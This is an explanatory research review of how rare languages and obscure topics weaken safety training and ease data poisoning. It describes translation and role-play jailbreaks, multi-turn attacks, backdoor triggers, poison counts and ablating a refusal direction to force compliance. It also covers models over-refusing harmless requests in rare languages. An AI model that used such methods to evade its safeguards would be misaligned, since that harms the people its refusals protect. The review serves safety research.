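# Rare regions of training data as a weak point for safety training and for data poisoning

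## What a rare region is and what is claimed about it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from collections of text that cover some languages, dialects and topics much more than others. A *rare region* is a set of inputs for which the training data contain few examples, such as questions in Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, or questions about a little-known chip maker. Researchers have made two claims about rare regions. The *safety claim* is that training a model to refuse harmful requests works worst there. The *poisoning claim* is that someone trying to corrupt a model by planting malicious text in its training data needs the least text there. The two claims rest on different experiments, and one could be true without the other.

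### Training a model and attacking it

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008 and publishes a new crawl, typically of more than two billion pages, about once a month. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study that found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 had trained on filtered versions of its archive.

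Pretraining gives a model knowledge and fluency but does little to stop it from helping with a crime. Safety training later teaches it to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developers intend. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that human raters prefer. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, that most such methods need large annotated datasets and many human judgments, both of which are scarce for many languages.

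A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it should refuse. The attacker changes only the wording, not the model or its training data. The change can be as simple as translating the request into another language.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the developer is still gathering data. The attacker puts malicious examples where a developer will collect them, for instance on public web pages, and the model learns from them. Some poisoning plants a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a *trigger* is present. The trigger may be a word, a string or some other feature of the input. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, from the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a model that writes safe code one year and vulnerable code the next. Ordinary testing easily misses a backdoor. In one set of experiments in *PoisonBench* (2024), most poisoned models performed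 within 2% of clean ones when the trigger was absent. Other poisoning uses no trigger and changes what the model tells everyone about some subject. For both jailbreaks and poisoning, researchers report the *attack success rate*, the share of test attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants.

### How thinly the web covers most languages

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' command of 30 languages, lists each language's number of speakers and its share of the pages in Common Crawl's March 2026 crawl. The table shows ten of these languages. Its last column converts each share into a number of pages, assuming a crawl of two billion pages.

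| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages in a crawl of two billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06% | 820 million |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 120 million |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% | 100 million |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 13 million |
| Thai | 70 | 0.37% | 7.4 million |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 980,000 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 760,000 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 200,000 |
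| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 60,000 |
| Dzongkha | 0.17 | 0.0001% | 2,000 |

These shares change slowly. For the July 2026 crawl, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports 40.58% for English, 1.35% for Turkish, 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic. Statisticians call a distribution like this long-tailed because a few categories hold most of the material and a great many each hold almost none.

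A language's share of the pages depends surprisingly little on its number of speakers. Icelandic has about two pages per speaker, while Tamil has one page for every 87 speakers. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but a tiny share, because the web in the Philippines is mostly in English. The term *low-resource language* therefore usually means a language with little digitized text to train on, however many speakers it has.

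A language's page share is related to how well models handle it. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into other languages and back, and the quality of the result closely followed the logarithm of the language's page share (a correlation of 0.86). The penalty for rare languages has been shrinking with newer models. These findings concern competence, so they don't show whether refusals also vary with page share.

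### Three measures of rarity

Counting documents per language is the most common measure, but it is less precise than the decimals suggest. Common Crawl (2024) runs an automatic language detector on HTML pages only and reports the main language of each page. The detector recognizes 160 languages, so any other language has no share in the results. Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, including Khmer and Dzongkha. The shares also depend on whether pages or websites are counted. Mortazavi and colleagues compare the page shares with a survey of whole websites, where English rises to 49.6% and Persian to 0.9%.

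Researchers also disagree on where "low-resource" begins. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) sets its cutoffs at 1% and 0.1% of Common Crawl, which makes Bengali a medium-resource language. MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful requests in several languages, classes Bengali as low-resource. Burkert and colleagues put Arabic and Korean in their top tier, while the other two schemes class them as medium. Comparing averages for "low-resource languages" across papers therefore requires checking which languages each average includes.

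A rare region may also have fewer authors than its document count suggests. In FineWeb-2, a multilingual web dataset, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 8.3% of the Turkmen pages to state media, compared with 0.2% of the Chinese pages. *Infini-News* (2026), which covers ten years of crawled news, reports months in which a rare language had a single publisher. These findings show how much of a rare region one source can supply, though none of them is a case of poisoning.

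Researchers measure how rare a topic is by counting mentions of it, because counting text by language does not show this. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with about ten thousand. Counting documents that mention only one of the two also predicted accuracy overall, but not for pairs that appeared together fewer than five times, which is where a simpler count would be most useful. Facts that were rare in one of the five datasets they compared were mostly rare in the others too.

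A model may also learn about a concept from others close to it in meaning. In *Nightshade*, a study of poisoned image generators, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) therefore counted each concept together with these related concepts. On that measure, "sculpture" is about 27 times as common as "anime", though the two words appear almost equally often.

The third measure is public interest in a topic, which is practical to use when a developer keeps its training data secret. In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) sorted topics into popular and obscure by monthly Google searches and Wikipedia page views. They paired each popular topic with an obscure one from the same field, for example Nvidia with the smaller chip maker Lattice Semiconductor. But how often people look up a topic can differ from how much text about it a model was trained on. A scandal from last week can draw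 millions of searches and appear nowhere in a model's training data, while thousands of automatically generated pages about a village may have almost no readers. The number of results a search engine returns is closer to a count of documents, but it can also mislead. In *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a search for an uncited academic paper returned 49.3 million results because its title was a short everyday phrase.

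Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no single agreed definition of the long tail. They consider low frequency necessary but not sufficient, and they separate linguistic, cultural, specialist and time-related rarity. The safety claim mostly concerns rare languages and the poisoning claim mostly concerns rare concepts, so evidence for the two often rests on different measures.

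### Rare in pretraining, or missing from safety training

A language can be rare in a model's training data in two ways. It may be rare in pretraining, so the model interprets it poorly. Or it may be common in pretraining but absent from safety training, so the model can interpret a harmful request in that language well but has not been trained on any examples of refusing one. Many languages are both rare in pretraining and absent from safety training.

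Plentiful text without matching safety training seems common. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and testing in more than one, though some developers may have done the work without reporting it. The shortage can arise because much safety training relies on preference data, which are human comparisons of answers, and these can be scarce. Mortazavi and colleagues describe a Persian corpus of 72.9 billion tokens (the word pieces that models process) but find that Persian preference data remain limited, so they call the language "annotation-scarce".

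The opposite case is harder to find in practice. According to Burkert and colleagues, every major laboratory gives Korean and Arabic dedicated training after pretraining, while Czech and Indonesian get none despite having larger web shares. But Korean and Arabic are not truly rare, and training after pretraining covers much besides safety. A clearer example would be a developer who translates thousands of refusals into Kinyarwanda and adds no other Kinyarwanda text.

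Lemofouet and colleagues name both shortages among the causes of weak safety in low-resource languages, and they find the two together in African languages. A comparison between English and Yoruba therefore cannot separate their effects. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because writing refusals takes far less text than teaching a model a language well.

### Clean count, poison count and poison rate

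Three quantities describe a poisoning attack. The *clean count* is the number of legitimate training examples in a given region. The *poison count* is the number of malicious examples the attacker gets into the training data, and the *poison rate* is the fraction of all training data that they make up.

Suppose a developer trains on one billion documents, including 400 million in English and 10,000 in a rare language. An attacker plants 100 documents in one of these languages. The poison count is 100 and the poison rate is about one in ten million, whichever language the attacker chooses. But the ratio of malicious to clean documents within the language differs. In the rare language, there is one malicious document for every 100 clean ones. In English, there is one for every four million, and the attacker would have to plant four million documents to match the ratio in the rare language.

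In the example, attacking the rare language appears to take 40,000 times less poisoned data. This is true only if an attack's success depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean data within the targeted region, which has to be tested experimentally.

### What would count against each claim

Stated precisely, the safety claim is that when a tester gives one safety-trained model a fixed set of harmful requests in several languages, dialects or styles, the attack success rate rises as the clean count falls. Equal success rates across languages whose page shares differ a thousandfold would count against the claim, provided the model understood the requests. A model that doesn't understand a request may answer in gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor useful to anyone.

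Other evidence would count against the explanation but not the pattern. Models might do as badly in a plentiful language with no safety training as in a rare one, or training on a modest number of refusals in the rare language might close the gap. In either case, the cause would be what developers left out of safety training, and scarcity in pretraining would matter much less than the claim suggests.

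Let *n* be the number of clean examples in a region, and *k* the smallest number of poisoned examples that raises the attack success rate to a fixed level, such as one half. The poisoning claim is that *k* falls as *n* falls, if the model, the kind of attack and the training method stay the same. Shan and colleagues reason that an attacker only has to offset the clean data on the target concept and related ones, which is a small fraction of the training data for any single concept. If offsetting were all that mattered, *k* would grow in proportion to *n*.

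The strongest evidence against this claim would be a *k* that stays the same whether *n* is ten thousand or 400 million. This is plausible because Anthropic found that about 250 documents were enough for one kind of backdoor in models of very different sizes, although that experiment varied the total amount of clean data, not the clean count around the trigger. Comparisons between famous and obscure topics are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the topics differ in more than their clean counts. A better test would keep the topic fixed and change only the number of honest documents about it.

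The safety claim could hold even if the poisoning claim is false. The safety claim is about how far lessons taught in one region carry into another, and it needs no malicious text. The poisoning claim is about how honest and malicious examples of the same thing compete. If a model needed a few hundred examples to learn any new association, whatever else it had read, *k* would be the same everywhere, and refusals taught in English could still fail in Kinyarwanda. A model with a poor grasp of Kinyarwanda might even need more poisoned documents there, because it would learn less from each one.

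Conversely, a developer could add enough Kinyarwanda refusals to stop most jailbreaks in that language without changing the number of honest Kinyarwanda documents about, say, a local election. A false story about that election could then be as easy to plant as before.

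## How often models comply with harmful requests in low-resource languages

Most evidence for the safety claim comes from translating harmful English requests into other languages and counting how often a model complies. The first large results, from 2023, showed a wide gap in compliance between common and rare languages. By 2025 the gap had almost disappeared in two leading commercial models when translation was the only jailbreak technique used. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, still complied several times as often in low-resource languages. Combining translation with other jailbreak techniques changes the pattern again.

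### The 2023 findings

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard English test set, into 12 languages. They translated GPT-4's answers back into English with the same tool, and human annotators labelled each answer as compliance, refusal or unclear. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the English requests. The paper reports an attack success rate of 79% for low-resource languages.

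The 79% figure is a combined rate, which counts a request as successful if GPT-4 complied in any of four languages. The rates for single languages were 53% for Zulu, 43% for Scots Gaelic, 29% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani, an average of 35%. For four high-resource languages (Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi), the combined rate was 11% and the average was 3%. The gap is large by either measure. The average is closer to what a speaker of one such language would encounter, while the combined rate describes an attacker who keeps trying languages. The combined rate can only rise as more languages are added. If success in each language were independent of the others, the four low-resource rates would combine to 84%, so 79% is roughly what repeated attempts should produce.

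Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages to build the MultiJail test set. They tested ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, and used GPT-4 to label English translations of the answers as safe, unsafe or invalid. Both models gave unsafe answers to less than 1% of the English requests. ChatGPT's unsafe rate averaged 4.3% in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource ones and 14.9% in low-resource ones. GPT-4's averages were 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. These figures are the source of the common statement that low-resource languages are about three times as risky as high-resource ones.

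For ChatGPT, much of that gap comes from Bengali, even though Bengali is far more common on the web than Swahili. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28% of the Bengali requests, but to an average of only about 8% of those in Swahili and Javanese, which is below the medium-resource average. GPT-4's gap depends less on Bengali, since Swahili and Javanese still average about 9%. The two 2023 papers both tested the same version of GPT-4 in Bengali and found similar rates, 13.3% and 12.7%, despite using different requests and different judges.

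### Plain requests to newer models

Two years later, *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages. It classed English, Spanish, German and Chinese as high-resource, Arabic, Turkish and Korean as medium-resource, and Bengali, Swahili and Telugu as low-resource. GPT-4o judged the answers in their original languages. The table averages the unsafe rates on 200 plain requests from HarmBench, a broader test set than AdvBench. The numbers after the Llama and Qwen model names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

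| Model | English | High-resource (including English) | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 11.0% | 21.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 10.8% | 36.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.0% | 3.8% | 8.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5% | 14.1% | 20.7% | 36.3% |

The two commercial models behaved nearly the same in high- and low-resource languages. GPT-4o's averages for the two groups differed by three or four requests out of 200, and Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly safer in the rarer languages than in English. All four open-weight models complied clearly more often in low-resource languages. The smaller Llama complied with 6% of the English requests and 54% of the Bengali ones. Models tended to respond unsafely more often in languages where their general accuracy was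 lower (a rank correlation of −0.70).

Atil and colleagues also ran the AdvBench requests that Yong's team had used. GPT-4 had complied with 13.3% of these in Bengali in 2023, while GPT-4o complied with 0.8%. AdvBench had been public for two years by then, so developers may have trained their models on it or on similar requests. GPT-4o's 8% on the Bengali HarmBench requests is probably the fairer estimate of how often it complies with harmful requests in Bengali.

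*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, May 2026) also found that translation alone had become a weak attack. Marx and Dunaiski sent MultiJail requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and labelled the answers by hand. Only DeepSeek's rate of harmful answers exceeded 10%, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Language had no statistically significant effect on whether an answer was harmful (*p* = 0.089).

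That is weak evidence that no gap remains. The study used only 47 requests, so DeepSeek's Zulu rate comes from about eight answers. English also had the lowest rate for every model. And the researchers kept only requests that scored well above average when translated back into English.

Marx and Dunaiski contrast their low rates with a figure of 83.49% for Swahili that they attribute to Deng's team. That figure presumably comes from Deng's separate test with an added jailbreak instruction. It cannot be a rate for plain translation, because ChatGPT averaged 14.9% on plain translations across the three low-resource languages. The improvement on plain requests is therefore much smaller than the comparison suggests.

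### Combining translation with other jailbreaks

Attackers can also combine translation with a role-play instruction. Deng and colleagues put a popular English one in front of each request. ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to 72% in English and averaged 81% in the other nine languages, with little difference between common and rare ones. When they translated the instruction as well, the average fell to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suspect that ChatGPT did not fully understand the translated instruction, which would mean that its poor command of those languages made the attack less effective.

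Atil and colleagues tested two attacks. One restates the request in formal logic, and the other adds rules against refusing and text optimized to make the model agree. They conclude that these attacks reverse the usual pattern, making high-resource languages more vulnerable than low-resource ones. The compliance rates support this for both Qwen models and the smaller Llama. With the optimized prompt, for example, the smaller Qwen's average rate was 95% in high-resource languages and 72% in low-resource ones.

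GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. With the same prompt, its HarmBench rate averaged 21% in high-resource languages and 53% in low-resource ones, with 15% in English and 82% in Bengali. The larger Llama also remained much weaker in low-resource languages. So a model can look equally safe in every language on plain requests and still have a large gap between languages under attack. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues summarize this paper as finding low-resource languages more vulnerable to both jailbreaks, which fits the GPT-4o results but is the opposite of the paper's stated conclusion.

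Against Claude Sonnet 4, the optimized prompt never succeeded in English on HarmBench, but it succeeded 45% of the time in Chinese, 44% in Turkish and 48% in Swahili. Chinese is not a low-resource language, so scarcity of text is a poor explanation. It seems more likely that the model's defence works best in English.

Models are even more likely to comply when a harmful request is spread over several messages. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 such conversations that had already succeeded against other models in English. Automated versions succeeded 73% of the time in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. Zulu and Xhosa, the two rarest languages, therefore looked the safest, but models also gave the most gibberish and irrelevant answers in them.

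Native speakers then corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves. Success rose by about 12 points in Xhosa, 13 in Zulu, 20 in Afrikaans and 15 in English. The researchers conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, but the English messages needed no translation, so much of the gain probably came from people adapting to the model's replies. Individual skill also mattered a great deal, as the three Zulu speakers' success rates ranged from 29% to 79%.

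### Separating the model, the request and the language

An attack success rate combines the effects of how readily a model complies in general, how hard the requests are to recognize as harmful, and any problem specific to one language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these effects with item response theory, a method from educational testing. A pupil's raw exam score depends partly on how hard the questions were, so the method estimates the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties together from all the answers. In this study the pupils are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a correct answer is a safe response.

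The probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 50%, and 2 becomes 88%). The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's general robustness;
- δ, how much more or less robust that model is in this language than in English;
- β, the difficulty of the request in English;
- γ, the extra difficulty that the language adds to every request, for every model;
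- τ, the extra difficulty of this particular request in this particular language;
- α, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose a model with θ = 1 receives a request with β = 0 and α = 2. It responds safely 88% of the time in English and 80% of the time in a language with γ = 0.3. If the request also has τ = 0.7 in that language, the rate drops to 50%.

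The answers alone cannot separate γ from τ, because raising γ and lowering every τ by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore chose the 40 requests that behaved most consistently across languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other requests, the method pulls τ towards zero unless the data clearly support a larger value. The choice of the 40 is imperfect, since in simulations resembling the real data, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen requests did have language-specific difficulty, depending on how common such requests were.

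Zhang and colleagues ran MultiJail on 16 models from five families. Most were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They tested the models with different settings for the randomness of the output, for a total of 61 configurations, and ran every request ten times in each. GPT-5.2 judged the resulting 1.9 million responses.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations but only six of the other 45 (all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones). Grok's unsafe rate was 22% in English, 15% in Javanese and Swahili, and 12% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was only about 3%, so its ordering of languages matters little. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the safety claim predicts.

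The reversal also appeared on XSafety, a differently built test set, so it does not seem to be specific to MultiJail. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, including eight GPT configurations. The researchers have no firm explanation, but they suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

The language of a request alone barely predicted whether the response would be safe. Given one safe and one unsafe response, a predictor based on each language's average rate ranked the safe one higher 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The full method did so 94% of the time, and 87.5% of the time for a language left out of the fitting. Most of the variation in safety among these models therefore comes from the model and the request.

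Rarity still made some difference. After allowing for each language's general effect, 44% of the requests outside the chosen 40 were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on the next. An attacker who resends a request would therefore gain more in those languages than the average rates suggest.

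### What can inflate or hide the gap

Translation errors can distort the measured rate of unsafe responses. In MultiJail's Bengali version, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming a car, and 57% of the responses counted as unsafe. The hot-wiring request produced the five largest values of τ in Zhang and colleagues' study, each in a different language. Native speakers made MultiJail's translations, but native speakers who checked 945 of those into Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11%.

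Overall, though, the effect of translation quality seems small. It explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%. A few bad translations matter most in a test with 50 requests, or for conclusions about a single topic.

Incoherent answers can make safety training look more effective than it is. In the 2023 test by Yong and colleagues, about two-thirds of GPT-4's answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. Some were nonsense, and in others GPT-4 only identified the language or translated the request. GPT-4 complied with just 29% of the harmful requests in Hmong, but it refused fewer than 5%. Among the Hmong answers that clearly complied or refused, 86% complied.

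The same problem may explain an odd result in the 2025 tests. On HarmBench, the larger Qwen was safer than the smaller one in nine languages, but in Swahili it complied with 39.5% of requests, compared with 17% for the smaller one. The smaller model may have been unable to write usable Swahili. The published rates are not enough to tell, because they cover only unsafe answers and do not separate safe answers from invalid ones.

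Misunderstood requests do not explain why Grok was safer outside English. Zhang and colleagues checked its responses in English and the three low-resource languages for signs of misunderstanding. They found such signs in 4% of the Javanese responses and a smaller share in the other languages. Removing those responses changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

Judges are another source of error. On 30 answers per language, chance-corrected agreement between GPT-5.2 and two human evaluators averaged 0.96 in English, 0.74 in Javanese and 0.73 in Bengali, where 1 is perfect. But it was also 0.73 in Chinese and 1 in Swahili, so agreement does not simply fall as languages get rarer, and the samples are small. Three AI judges compared on a larger set also agreed less in Javanese and Bengali than in English. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised GPT-4o mini's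 unsafe rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. That increase is larger than the difference between GPT-4o's high- and low-resource averages on HarmBench, so gaps of a point or two mean very little.

Compliance rates also don't measure how useful the answers are. Yong and colleagues counted any answer that engaged with the request as a success. They found that answers from an English role-play jailbreak were more detailed and used more sophisticated terms than answers to the translated requests. GPT-4 also misunderstood some of the translated requests, for example when it took a hacking "script" to be a script for a play. An attacker who reads English may therefore get less help by translating requests into Zulu than the success rate suggests. But even a crude answer could hurt someone who asks about self-harm in their own language.

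Finally, tests that use translated English requests miss some harms. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a case in which an OpenAI open-weight model, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A test that translates requests for bomb-making instructions would not detect this, because a model could refuse every such request in Hausa and still give dangerous advice about ordinary products.

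### The newest frontier models

For plain requests, evidence up to 2025 suggests that the gap has narrowed greatly in strong commercial models. It is harder to say whether the gap has closed in the latest models, because these studies only tested models released before the frontier releases of late 2026, and developers often report safety results without breaking them down by language.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, found that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including attacks from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. The report breaks down the results by type of harm, such as biology, violence and cybersecurity, but not by language. If most of the test prompts were in English, a weakness in Swahili would barely affect the totals.

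The model's own refusals are also only one layer of protection. Anthropic says its protections against people using Claude Mythos 5.1 to make chemical or biological weapons include real-time classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous content. Such a classifier could stop a harmful Swahili answer that the model produced, if it works well in Swahili. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without such safeguards, so its results describe the model alone.

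### Refusing legitimate questions

A model can also fail by refusing too much. If it refused every request in Dzongkha, its attack success rate would be zero, but it would be useless to anyone asking in Dzongkha about medicines or the law. A low attack success rate in a rare language is therefore a good result only if the model still answers ordinary questions in that language.

The studies above provide little evidence about this because nearly all of them use only requests meant to be harmful. MultiJail accidentally includes some harmless ones. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the English wording, it rated 45 of the 315 requests as benign or mostly harmless. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card online. The scoring counts a refusal of that question as a success, so it rewards a model for being overcautious.

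More refusals do not always mean more safety. Lemofouet and colleagues describe tests in 12 languages of India in which asking for answers in a rigid data format increased refusals without preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals and reports that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer of them than its predecessors, but it again gives no breakdown by language.

A better test would pair each harmful request with a harmless one that uses similar words, and have native speakers write both in every language. If a model refused only the harmful request in English but refused both in Javanese, it would be overcautious in Javanese. If it answered both in Javanese, its safety training would not have carried over to that language.

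## Why refusals learned in English fail to carry over

When a model answers a harmful request in Javanese that it refuses in English, it may have failed to represent the Javanese request as harmful, or it may have represented the harm and answered anyway. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, but in open-weight models researchers can find out by measuring what happens inside the model. Their results suggest that in many rare languages the model does represent the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. In the rarest languages the representation may break down, though studies disagree about this. Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 30 billion parameters.

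### From a request to a refusal

A model splits a request into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer in turn updates these numbers, called activations, and those from the last layer determine the next word. Partway through the layers, the activations for harmful requests begin to differ from those for harmless ones. If the difference is large enough, the model starts its answer with something like "I'm sorry".

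Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction in the activations controls most of this behaviour in English. To compute this *refusal direction*, researchers record the activations for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, at the same layer and token position, and subtract the averages:

r = (mean activation for harmful requests) − (mean activation for harmless requests)

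Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. The score of any activation x is r̂ · x, which measures how far x lies along r̂. Subtracting each activation's component along r̂ made chat models answer requests they had refused, and adding r made them refuse harmless requests.

A toy example shows how this can go wrong in another language. Suppose activations have only two numbers, instead of the thousands in a real model. In English, the average harmful request is at (5, 6) and the average harmless one is at (2, 2). Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8. Suppose also that the model refuses any request that scores above 5.

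| Language | Harmful average | Score | Harmless average | Score | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 6) | 7.8 | (2, 2) | 2.8 | Refuses only the harmful request |
| Language A | (3, 3) | 4.2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | Answers both |
| Language B | (2, 1.5) | 2.4 | (1.5, 1.75) | 2.3 | Answers both |

The model's responses look equally unsafe in Languages A and B. In Language A, adding r̂ once to every activation raises the scores to 5.2 for the harmful request and 2.0 for the harmless one, and the model then refuses only the harmful request. In Language B, adding three times r̂ raises the scores to 5.4 and 5.3, and the model refuses everything. Adding r̂ can strengthen a weak signal, but it does not help if the model barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

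Real models have no explicit cut-off, and one direction does not capture every kind of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that the directions differed. Those for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of tasks the model could not do.

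### One direction in many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages. When they removed the refusal direction computed from English requests from several models, compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well. The models therefore use much of the same internal mechanism to refuse in different languages.

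Wang and colleagues say translated requests still succeed because harmful and harmless requests are poorly separated outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for tight, distinct clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. But separation on this measure cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German, even though German had the lower score.

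Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. Ivanova repeated the experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 25% of the harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction reduced these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%.

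Ivanova concludes that directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusals in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. The Tajik activations must therefore contain part of the shared signal.

### Minionese

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, studied 18 languages in four tiers, based on how much training data exists for each:

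- Tier 1: English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French
- Tier 2: Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese
- Tier 3: Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili
- Tier 4: Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese

Each of 385 harmful requests from AdvBench was matched with a harmless one written to have the same structure and similar length. Every request appeared in four versions: a plain translation, one that mixed languages, one that changed the script, and one distorted by repeated translation. This gave 55,440 prompts. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

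On plain translations, Llama's compliance rose from about 8% in tier 1 to over 70% in tiers 3 and 4. It reached 100% in Yoruba, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 97% in Zulu. The other two models, Qwen and Aya, were safer in tier 4, with average compliance of about 55% and 35%.

These averages hide large differences within a tier. Llama complied with only 15% of the plain Hindi requests, although Hindi is in tier 3. Llama's tier 4 average was just under 80%, so Guaraní and Javanese together averaged only about 50%.

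The sharpest change came between tiers 2 and 3. Ifebi and colleagues treated each version of the requests in each language as one case, and counted the cases in which a model mostly refused. The share of these cases fell from 75% to 31% for Llama, from 88% to 50% for Qwen and from 75% to 31% for Aya. Very few cases were between mostly refusing and mostly complying. The researchers take this as a sign of a threshold, near which a small drop in the signal could switch a model's behaviour in a language from one to the other. However, each percentage is based on only 16 cases, so Llama's drop is from 12 cases to five.

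The compliance rates probably overstate how much harmful help the models gave. The study counted an answer as compliance if its automatic judge did not classify it as a refusal. It filtered out incoherent answers, but only by checking language, characters and length, so a fluent but irrelevant answer would still count.

Irrelevant answers can be common. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) counted them separately in *TukaBench*, a set of harmful requests in seven African languages. GPT-3.5 refused 56% of the English requests and 18% of the African-language ones. Irrelevant answers rose from 4% to 44%, while harmful answers did not increase.

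A high refusal rate can also be misleading. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model appeared to refuse all 500 harmful requests in Hausa. The study's judge rated 96% of these refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless requests. It often failed to engage with the Hausa text.

### Two ways to lose a refusal

To find where refusals were lost, Ifebi and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's activations. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for a probe that guesses.

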